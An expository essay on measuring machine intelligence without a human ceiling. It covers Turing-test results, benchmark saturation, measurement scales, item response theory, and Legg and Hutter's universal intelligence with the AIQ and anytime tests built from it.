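# Intelligence measures without a human ceiling

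## What a human ceiling is and how a test comes to have one

Most tests of machine intelligence compare machines with people. People write the questions and supply the answers, and a system counts as "human-level" once its score matches theirs. This works well enough while machines trail people, but it often fails once they catch up, because many of these tests have a human ceiling. A human ceiling is the point at which a test's scores stop rising as systems improve, because its designers built it around human performance. Two systems at the ceiling get the same score even if one is far more capable than the other.

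Researchers have proposed several measures that might avoid a human ceiling. Some are mathematical definitions that never mention people. Others rate systems by the games they win against each other, the length of the jobs they can finish, how quickly they learn something unfamiliar, or whether they solve problems that nobody had solved before. All of these may still depend on human performance, since people tend to be involved somewhere, often in choosing the tasks or grading the results. The oldest test in the field is a good place to start because its ceiling is easy to see.

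### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In its usual modern form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one a person and one a machine, and then says which is the person. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the person correctly after five minutes of questioning.

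A perfect imitator sends only messages that a person might have typed, so the interrogator can only guess and picks the machine half the time. That makes 50% the natural limit. An ability to multiply twenty-digit numbers instantly would not improve the machine's score, and revealing it would lose the game.

Turing knew this. To the objection that accurate arithmetic would give the machine away, he replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621, when the correct sum is 105721. Turing also took seriously the worry that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person's and fail the game for that reason. He replied only that this worry would not matter if a machine did play well. His reply supports using the game to show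 that a machine thinks, but not to measure how well it thinks.

The difference became clear when language models started to win. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party game with two groups, university students and paid online workers. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), covers 1,023 five-minute games. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played with one of two prompts. The bare prompt told it to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave some background, such as recent news. The other prompt added the persona of a 19-year-old introvert who is fluent in internet slang, writes very short replies and lacks wide knowledge of the world. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it.

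These numbers make no sense as intelligence scores. Both versions were the same model, yet the one told to act less knowledgeable scored twice as high. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, about the same as GPT-4o, a far more capable model that scored 21% with the bare prompt.

The rise from 50% to 73% doesn't reflect extra intelligence either. According to Jones and Bergen, interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a system can fit that idea better than a real person does. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, so ignorance was a good sign that a witness was human. The human witnesses might have done just as well if they, like the models, had been told to play a slangy teenager. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won because they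 made mistakes the way a person would.

Jones and Bergen argue against the idea that the model succeeded through superficial tricks alone, since it had to seem more human than the actual person it was competing against. That seems fair, since passing for a particular kind of teenager takes skill. But the target is fixed, and a system that moves past it in any direction scores worse.

The position of the limit depends on the judges. In an earlier two-party version of the test, reported in Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), interrogators talked to a single witness and decided whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. A perfect imitator would therefore have scored 67%, and more suspicious judges would have lowered that limit.

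### Five sources of a ceiling

The imitation game has a human ceiling because its criterion is resemblance to a person, so being better than a person doesn't count. A test with an open-ended criterion can still have a ceiling because of its items, scoring rule, unit or judges.

The familiar kind of ceiling comes from a test's questions, because a system that answers them all correctly cannot score any higher. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, appeared in 2020, when the best model scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and from 2024 on the leading models scored between 88% and 93%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A model that answers correctly therefore cannot score much above 93%, because it loses marks where the answer key is wrong.

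This condition is called saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the uncertainty in that gap, and found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks.

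That count depends on a judgement call about sampling error. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the two models score 92% and 90%. The sampling error on the gap is about 0.4 percentage points, so a gap of 2 points is real. Akhtar and colleagues instead calculate the error as though there were only 100 questions, the square root of the actual number, to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating their results. The error grows to about 4 points, and the same gap is no longer distinguishable from chance. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changes under other settings, so it looks solid, but the "nearly half" figure is less certain.

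Saturation also differs from reaching human level. Several models can exceed the human score but still score differently from one another, so the test can still distinguish between them. The items impose a human ceiling because people have to write them and know the answers.

Sometimes the scoring formula sets the ceiling. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, efficiency beyond 1.15 times a human baseline earns no further credit.

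A test's units can also create a ceiling, though less obviously. If a system's score is its rank among human test-takers, every system that beats them all gets the same score. Tasks can instead be measured by how long people take to do them. Hours have no maximum, but someone has to be timed doing each task, so this can't measure tasks that no person can do. Long tasks are also hard to time. Lee estimates that timing one programmer on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part.

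Finally, a test can have a human ceiling because of its judges. Suppose club chess players are asked which of two moves is stronger, when both are deeper than anything they would find themselves. If they cannot tell, their votes will split about evenly however large the true difference is, giving the same 50% result as in the imitation game. Or they will judge by something they can see, such as how bold each move looks, which is probably worse. Long work projects raise a milder form of this problem. Lee notes that people might not agree on whether such a task was done well even after it is finished.

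### What the numbers on a scale mean

A scale without a ceiling can still have numbers that mean very little. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information.

An ordinal scale shows only order. The classic example is the mineral hardness scale, where relabeling hardnesses 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 4 and 9 would lose no information. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, but the zero is a convention. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C, and the steps are still equal in Fahrenheit (50, 68, 86). But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratio scales, such as those for length and duration, have a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too. Four hours is twice as long as two hours, whether measured in hours or minutes.

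"Twice as intelligent" therefore needs a ratio scale, with a zero that stands for no intelligence. IQ has no such zero. Its average is 100 by convention, and if psychologists moved the average to 0, scores of 140 and 70 would become 40 and −30. Stevens described intelligence scales as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and he thought nobody needed to define zero intelligence. A later table of his, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw test scores as ordinal. On that view, even "five points better" is doubtful, because going from 90% to 95% on an exam may take far more improvement, or less, than going from 50% to 55%.

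Statisticians have disputed the scheme ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use it to guide the design of statistical software ignore the original criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. Stevens admitted that psychologists often got useful results from averages his rules forbade. The scheme is safer for checking what someone may claim from a score than for deciding which statistics to compute.

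### From right answers to an ability estimate

To get more than an order out of a test, one needs a model of how ability turns into right answers. The usual choice is the logistic curve, an S-shaped function that gives the probability of success, P, from the gap between ability and difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

The slope a sets how sharply the probability of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. If a = 1 and an item has difficulty 1, a system of ability 1 solves it half the time. At ability 3 the probability is 0.88, at ability 5 it is 0.98, and at ability 7 it is 0.998. Each equal step in ability raises the probability of success by less than the one before.

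If the model holds and a = 1, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so differences in ability are meaningful. Ratios are still meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same.

Item response theory is the family of statistical models that fits such curves to real tests. It estimates test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* (Livingston, 2020) explains that the theory's main assumption is that a single number for each test-taker determines the chance of success on every item. Few real tests fit this assumption exactly. A history exam that mixes government, technology and the arts measures more than one ability, though it may fit closely enough to be useful. The simplest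 version of the theory gives each item only a difficulty, and a common extension also gives each item its own slope. The assumption lets testers link items that no one took together. If one group answers sets A and B and another answers sets A and C, the shared set A puts B and C on the same scale.

None of this rescues a test that is too easy. Suppose a test has 100 items, all of difficulty 0 and slope 1. The best estimate of ability is then the point at which the curve predicts the observed score:

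| Items solved | Estimated ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 51 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 98 | 3.89 | 0.71 |
| 99 | 4.60 | 1.01 |
| 100 | no finite value | – |

In the middle of the range, one more right answer moves the ability estimate by 0.04. Near the top, it moves the estimate by 0.70, over seventeen times as much, so a lucky guess or a faulty question can look like a large gain in ability. Briggs explains why in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*. Each item contributes information equal to a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability of a correct answer, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total information. An item that the system is nearly certain to solve has P close to 1 and contributes almost nothing. For a perfect score, a higher ability estimate always fits better, so no finite estimate fits best.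 In Briggs's data from a 31-item Colorado mathematics test, two of the 1,500 students answered every item correctly, and the software returned infinity for them.

The standard way to get a finite ability estimate from an extreme score is to assume in advance how ability is distributed in the population, which pulls the estimate toward the average. This is reasonable for schoolchildren but odd for a machine that may be better than everyone in the population. Harder items solve the underlying problem, as long as someone can write them and check the answers. Without them, estimates become very uncertain. For example, the evaluation group METR used a nearly saturated task suite to estimate the length of tasks one 2026 model could complete, and the result ranged from 5 to 66 hours of human work.

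Four questions apply to any measure that is supposed to work past human level. What does it actually measure? Where are people involved, whether as writers of the tasks, as the baseline, as opponents or as graders? What is its upper limit, if not human performance? Does the size of the difference between two scores mean anything, or only their order?

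## Universal intelligence: success across all computable environments

One way to avoid a human ceiling is to define intelligence without mentioning people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known measure, universal intelligence, is an agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) is a two-page conference paper that outlines the idea. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) sets out the mathematics and responds to critics.

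Legg and Hutter rejected an IQ-style score from the start because they wanted an absolute score that depends only on the machine itself. An IQ compares one person with a population. Some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the population of machines changes whenever technology improves, so a machine's IQ would fall each time someone built a better one.

### From seventy definitions to one

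In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about 70 definitions, mostly from psychologists and AI researchers. To build their own, they started from ten that describe human intelligence. For example, the psychologist W. F. Dearborn called it "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". David Wechsler, who designed some of the standard IQ tests, described it as acting purposefully, thinking rationally and dealing effectively with the environment.

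These definitions all describe someone dealing with a situation outside themselves. They also imply a goal, since nobody can succeed or profit without one, and their emphasis on learning implies that the person doesn't fully know the situation in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these ideas and defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Other definitions list particular abilities. A statement signed by 52 experts, for instance, mentions reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, so they don't need a list. That helps when measuring machines that surpass people, because a machine might succeed through abilities that people lack.

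The definition has held up fairly well. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places judging an agent by how well it copes with its environments among the approaches closest to a consensus. The idea comes from descriptions of human intelligence, but the measure doesn't use human performance as a baseline.

### Agents, environments and reward

Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into mathematics using the standard setup of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Formally, an agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment is a similar rule for observations and rewards. The agent's inner workings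 don't matter, so it could be a program or a person pressing keys.

One of their examples is a game with two coins. The agent guesses whether the toss will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

The agent learns how well it is doing from the reward, so it doesn't need language. Legg and Hutter compare this to training a dog with treats, since nobody can explain a trick to a dog. But the score doesn't show whether an agent did badly because it couldn't do the task or because it hadn't worked out what the task was.

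Rewards also arrive at different times, so the measure needs a rule for adding them up. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn. Another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first has 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 turns the first has 900 and the second 936. Which agent is better depends on how much early rewards matter compared with late ones. Legg and Hutter let each environment determine this weighting, but include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. An agent's expected total in any environment therefore lies between 0 and 1.

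The sum needs this cap, or something like it, to be well defined. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, an agent's expected payoff across all computable possibilities is undefined if its payoffs have no upper limit. Short programs can describe enormous numbers, so the payoffs can grow faster than the weights shrink.

Finally, the environments must be computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probabilities of what they will do. They can still be random. For example, a very short program can calculate that each side of a fair coin has probability one half, even though no program can predict a series of tosses. Without the restriction, most environments would have no structure to learn, and no computer could run them. Legg and Hutter think the restriction excludes little of importance, since no known law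 of physics is uncomputable in this sense.

### Why simpler environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. The answer 10 counts as correct only because its rule is simpler.

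An agent that reasons well can still be unlucky. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone points to a series of $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" each time. Answering "yes" wins the note, so by the 13th note any sensible player says "yes", not knowing that this time the answer will get them shot. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test should reward good reasoning on average, even if such reasoning fails in some environments. A test can do this by giving simpler environments more weight.

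They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because the shortest way to produce it is usually to write it out. The reference machine is the universal computer that runs these programs, and the choice of machine matters a great deal.

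A complex environment can be easy. A world with elaborate rules would be complex, but if it gave the maximum reward whatever the agent did, even an agent that did nothing would succeed. The weights depend on complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor is about which description of the world to believe.

### The formula and a worked example

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, because a bit has two possible values. An environment of complexity K therefore has weight 2^(−K), and the universal intelligence of an agent π is

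Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, K(μ) is its complexity, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and the sum runs over all computable environments that satisfy the cap on reward.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits. Agent A does very well in the simplest and badly elsewhere. Agent B does fairly well in the simplest and very well in the other two.

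| Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.1250 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1125 | 0.0875 |
| 5 bits | 0.0313 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0063 | 0.0281 |
| 8 bits | 0.0039 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0004 | 0.0035 |
| Total | | | | 0.119 | 0.119 |

The agents tie. B earns nine times as much as A in the most complex environment, but this adds only 0.003 to its score. A makes up the difference by earning 0.025 more in the simplest environment.

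Nobody can fill in such a table for infinitely many environments, but Legg and Hutter could still rank some simple agents by argument. An agent that acts at random scores low. An agent that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher in almost every environment. That agent even outranks Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because Deep Blue can only play chess, which is just one environment.

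Memory helps too. In an environment that rewards an agent only for changing its action each turn, the table-keeper fails unless it also records its own last move. Planning helps in an environment like a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward immediately, while climbing earns nothing until the next turn, when sliding down earns sixteen times what resting would earn on that turn. An agent that looks only one turn ahead will mostly stay at the bottom. These rankings match common sense, which is some evidence that the formula measures the right thing. For more sophisticated agents, though, Legg and Hutter say it is usually hard to establish which scores higher.

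### AIXI, the upper limit

The formula has no human ceiling because it does not include human performance. Its upper limit is the score of the best possible agent. Hutter had already defined that agent and named it AIXI.

AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its situation and giving each one the weight 2^(−K). After every observation, it raises the weights of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It then works through the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI can still lose in a particular environment, and it would say "yes" to the 13th note like anyone else, but no agent has a higher average reward across all environments when each is weighted by 2^(−K).

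Even AIXI can't reach a perfect score. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use a version of the measure that runs from 0 to 1. They point out that one computable environment never gives any reward and another always gives the maximum, whatever the agent does. Every agent therefore scores strictly between 0 and 1.

Nobody knows where people fall on this scale. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter considered the opposite possibility, that people are already close to the top, which he doubted but could not rule out. So the measure could in principle register progress past human level, but it is unclear how much room there is for it.

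*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, uses the scale to describe the future of AI. It places human-level AI on the scale, then superintelligence, then AIXI at the far end, but says the score isn't meant literally. Because nobody can calculate the score, the report defines its concrete threshold for superintelligence by comparison with people. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

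They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning method that starts without any training data, so a fair comparison would first give it the model's data. Even then, a specialised model might do better on a particular set of benchmarks, because AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the range of tasks grows very wide.

AIXI considers only computable environments, but it is itself uncomputable, so it can't represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that can reason about environments containing agents like themselves.

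### Nobody can compute the score

Finding an environment's complexity requires checking that no shorter program produces it. Some shorter programs run forever, and no general method can tell which. A researcher who finds a program for an environment therefore knows that the environment's complexity is at most that program's length, but can rarely be sure that it isn't lower.

Legg and Hutter reply that they offer a definition, not a test, and compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, so in practice people run many statistical checks. If those checks were the definition, someone could design a regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Similarly, researchers can build practical tests that estimate universal intelligence from a sample of environments.

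This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't help anyone compare the intelligence of two real systems. For that comparison, only the quality of the estimate matters.

### The choice of reference machine

Program lengths depend on the computer that runs the programs. In the example, another reference machine might swap the complexities of the first two environments, so that the first takes 5 bits and the second 3. The two agents were tied, but with this machine A's score would fall from 0.119 to 0.054 and B's would rise to 0.138, more than twice A's, even though neither agent has changed.

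Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could happen. Their main protection is that any universal machine can imitate any other if it first receives a translating program. Switching machines therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity. But even a few bits can change the weights substantially, by a factor of 4 for two bits and about 1,000 for ten. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple.

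Leike and Hutter showed that without such a restriction, AIXI can score close to zero. AIXI built for one reference machine takes a particular first action. There is an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent starts with that action, and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. This environment is computable, so the sum includes it. On a reference machine that gives it 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

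The trick also works in reverse, to raise the score of any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. If this environment has enough weight, the policy scores almost as high as any agent can. An AIXI built with these weights would also follow the policy, as long as it kept getting some reward. It would never find out whether the rewards would really stop, because that would require departing from the policy. On an ordinary reference machine, such an AIXI can score close to the minimum.

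A bad starting assumption is worse for an agent than for a pure predictor. A predictor with badly chosen weights makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then recovers, because it sees the right answers anyway, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so its bad assumption can last forever. Leike and Hutter concluded that universal intelligence is entirely subjective, which carries some weight because Hutter helped invent the measure.

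Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to require short translating programs between the chosen machine and some standard one, but choosing the standard raises the same problem. The requirement would also have to be strict, because a rigged machine of the second kind can need as few as 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the ranking he was looking for turned out not to exist.

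Other researchers have looked for conditions that a reasonable machine should meet. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is biased unless something constrains the choice of machine. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allowed negative rewards and proposed requiring every environment to have the same complexity as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments trade places. An agent that ignores rewards then scores 0, because whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the mirror image. An agent that seeks out punishment can have negative intelligence. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) later proved that if every agent indifferent to the sign of its rewards scores 0, then confusing rewards with punishments flips the sign of any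 agent's score.

This removes one absurd result, since an agent can no longer score highly by doing nothing. But it doesn't settle which reference machine to use. Alexander and Hutter's proof shows how to make any reference machine symmetric by adding one keyword to the start of each program, so a huge number of machines still qualify.

Alexander and Hutter also suggest that the dependence could be useful. If there are many kinds of intelligence, different machines could measure different kinds, and a machine on which chess-like environments have the shortest programs would measure chess ability. That may be true, but someone then has to decide which kind of intelligence to measure, so people still choose the weights even though human performance isn't the baseline.

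### Do simple worlds deserve the most weight?

Some critics reject the simplicity weighting whichever reference machine is used. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging decisions across many environments, but know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They argue that nature contains simple and complex things side by side, from elementary particles to galaxies and from cells to nations.

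The score sums over infinitely many environments, so the weights have to shrink eventually or the sum would have no limit. But giving less weight to environments with longer programs is a choice based on Occam's razor, and someone who doubts that principle has little reason to accept the score.

The weighting makes very capable systems hard to measure. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score. The exact cut-off would depend on the reference machine, and complex environments are so numerous that together they may keep more weight than this suggests. But a single complex environment counts for almost nothing; one of 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10^(−301). If a superhuman system differs from an expert only in succeeding at a few very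 complex tasks, their scores will be almost the same.

Genewein and colleagues accept that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters for building useful AI in this one. They suggest limiting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, or giving those tasks more weight. Under a strict limit, AIXI would lose many of its guarantees. Someone would also have to decide which tasks interest people, which would bring human judgement back into a measure designed to do without it. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that a useful measure needs a human frame of reference anyway.

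### Intelligence as reward

Another objection is that there is more to intelligence than collecting reward. Legg and Hutter answer that reward is only a signal, which the environment can attach to winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else, so an agent that always pursues reward may still have to pursue many different goals. They give a similar answer to the objection that the formula leaves out understanding, creativity or consciousness. The score already reflects any such quality that helps an agent succeed in some environment, and for their purpose they don't need a quality that never affects success.

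Legg and Hutter concede a weakness in their setup, since rewards don't come from the world outside games. In people, something internal interprets events as good or bad, as when a burn hurts. But an agent with full control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the world and rewards the agent. They treated this system as part of the environment to keep the mathematics simple.

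An alternative to adding up rewards is a utility function, which assigns a value directly to everything that happens to the agent. A forum post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, called for versions of both AIXI and the intelligence measure that use utility functions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the best policy for each utility function in a broad class, which is much of what such an agent needs. This answers the complaint that AIXI can only pursue rewards. To build an intelligence measure on this work, someone would still have to decide which utility functions to include and how much each should count.

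### No charge for computation

Universal intelligence does not depend on how much computation an agent uses. The agent and environment take turns, so the environment stays the same while the agent computes its next action. Two programs that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a second per move and the other a million years.

Many other definitions of intelligence take limited resources into account. The AI researcher Pei Wang, for example, defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter reply that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not count as more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They add that an agent that learns from little data does score higher on their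 measure, since a slow learner loses rewards while it learns.

The rat example is persuasive about the everyday meaning of "intelligence", but leaving computation out of the measure has strange consequences. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent can score arbitrarily close to AIXI by looking up AIXI's early moves in a large enough table, then repeating any fixed action once the table runs out. This works because later rewards count for less and less in their version of the measure, so moves made after a long enough table ends barely affect the score. Legg and Hutter accept such agents, even though they do no reasoning, because they care only about what a machine can do. In practice, the table would be impossibly large, and nobody has a general method for filling it in because AIXI's moves are uncomputable.

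### What a difference near the top means

On a fixed reference machine, the difference between two agents' scores is the difference in their expected reward when the environment is drawn at random according to the weights. A gain of 0.01 therefore means the same amount of expected reward anywhere on the scale, but it may not mean the same amount of intelligence.

Hutter illustrated the problem with chess. He supposed that perfect play has an intelligence of 1 and that programs approach it over time. Replacing each score I with 1/(1 − I) keeps the programs in the same order but changes the distances between them. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000. The second step goes from a tenth the size of the first to ten times its size, and perfect play becomes infinitely far away. Hutter found the original scale more plausible for chess, but the formula provides no basis for choosing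 between the two scales. As a measure of intelligence, the score is therefore at best ordinal near the top, and even the order may depend on the reference machine.

A tiny gap could still matter a lot in practice. Hutter imagined a society of agents close to AIXI in which a tiny advantage in score decides which agents survive or hold power. He compared this to a race in which a split second separates the winner from everyone else, though he admitted the analogy was weak.

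## Tests built from universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter defined universal intelligence but left building a workable test as a separate project. Later researchers estimate an agent's universal intelligence by sampling environments. They generate short programs at random, treat each one as an environment, and limit how long it may run. Then they let the agent act in each environment for a while and average its rewards.

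### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test of this kind and called the score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They choose each environment's program by generating random bits until the program is complete. A particular 10-bit program comes up about once in 1,000 draws, and a 20-bit one about once in a million. Simple environments therefore appear more often, so the rewards can be averaged without further weighting.

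This also avoids having to compute Kolmogorov complexity, because nobody has to find the shortest program for an environment. The drawback is that the testers know only the length of one program that produces the environment, not how complex the environment is.

The reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight one-character instructions for moving along a tape, changing the number there, reading, writing and looping. Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random number, so that environments can involve chance. On each turn, the program reads the agent's actions and writes two numbers. The first is the reward, rescaled to lie between −100 and 100, and the second is the observation.

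One example is the program `,..`, in which the comma reads a number and each full stop writes it out. If the number is the agent's latest action and the possible actions run from 0 to 4, action 4 earns 100 and action 0 earns −100. An agent that tries each action and sticks with the best will soon earn close to 100 per turn. Legg and Veness run every program a second time with the rewards reversed, which makes action 0 the best choice. An agent that always picks 4 averages zero over the two runs, and so does one that acts at random.

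Some programs never finish, so Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond on any turn, which removes about 10% of them. They also discard programs with no instruction to read or no instruction to write. They replace the cap on total reward with a fixed number of turns that all count equally.

They tested six agents, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs each. With 100,000 turns per program, the ranking was:

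| Rank | Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as a rough approximation of AIXI |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | Works like Q(0) but also gives earlier actions credit for a reward |
| 4 | Q(0) | Keeps a table of how much reward each action leads to in each situation |
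| 5 | Freq | Usually repeats the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| 6 | Random | Acts at random |

This is the order Legg and Veness expected, and MC-AIXI consistently scored higher when given more time to search ahead. But MC-AIXI learns slowly and lost its lead when the runs were shorter. Legg and Veness tried to modify it to do as well on short runs and failed. So which agent scores highest depends partly on how long the testers let each one learn.

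Legg and Veness got much the same results when they changed the number of symbols, swapped the order of reward and observation, or allowed more computation. These were all small changes to one reference machine, and they tried no other machine. A replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), got similar results for Freq and the three table-based learners but different ones for MC-AIXI. This is a little worrying because MC-AIXI is the most capable of the six agents.

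### The anytime intelligence test

A year before AIQ, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed a more ambitious test in *Measuring universal intelligence*. They wanted it to work for animals, people and machines, at any speed and at any level "up to and beyond human intelligence". They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop at any point and still get an estimate, though a longer test gives a better one.

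They argued that plain sampling would waste most of the test on trivial environments, because roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 or less would carry about 95% of the weight. The problem was milder in BF, but programs of up to ten symbols still made up almost 40% of Legg and Veness's valid programs, so a lot of testing time would go to very simple environments.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set two conditions on the environments in their test. First, at every point, the agent must have at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of moves. This excludes environments that always give the same reward. It also excludes ordinary checkers, because in some positions the player loses whatever they do, although giving more points for losing later would fix that. An agent may still make mistakes it can never undo, as in life. Second, rewards must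 run from −1 to 1, and a random agent must average zero.

Next, they replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that a computer can calculate. They add the length of an environment's program in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its longest response time in steps. If the program has 20 bits and never takes more than 1,024 steps to respond, the complexity is 20 + 10 = 30.

The test starts at complexity 1 and allows one microsecond for the first environment. After each environment, the complexity level rises or falls by a fraction equal to half the agent's average reward. An agent at level 10 that averages 0.6 moves up 30%, to 13. If it then averages −0.2, it drops 10%, to 11.7. The time allowed grows by half after every environment, regardless of the agent's reward, and no environment appears twice.

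The final score is the average reward over all environments, so it depends heavily on speed. The first 35 environments last less than a second each, and a person would probably score zero in all of them. If the person then averages 0.5 in the next 12, the last of which takes about two minutes, their score after 47 environments is 0.13. A program fast enough to average 0.5 in all 47 would score 0.5, even though it did no better than the person in the last 12. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also give a version that counts moves instead of seconds, which removes this advantage.

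The score can also be nearly the same for agents of very different ability, a problem that matters more above human level. Suppose each agent earns nothing beyond some level of complexity. The test will raise the level until the agent stops succeeding and then keep it near that point, where average rewards are close to zero. An agent stuck at level 1,000 could therefore score almost the same as one stuck at level 10.

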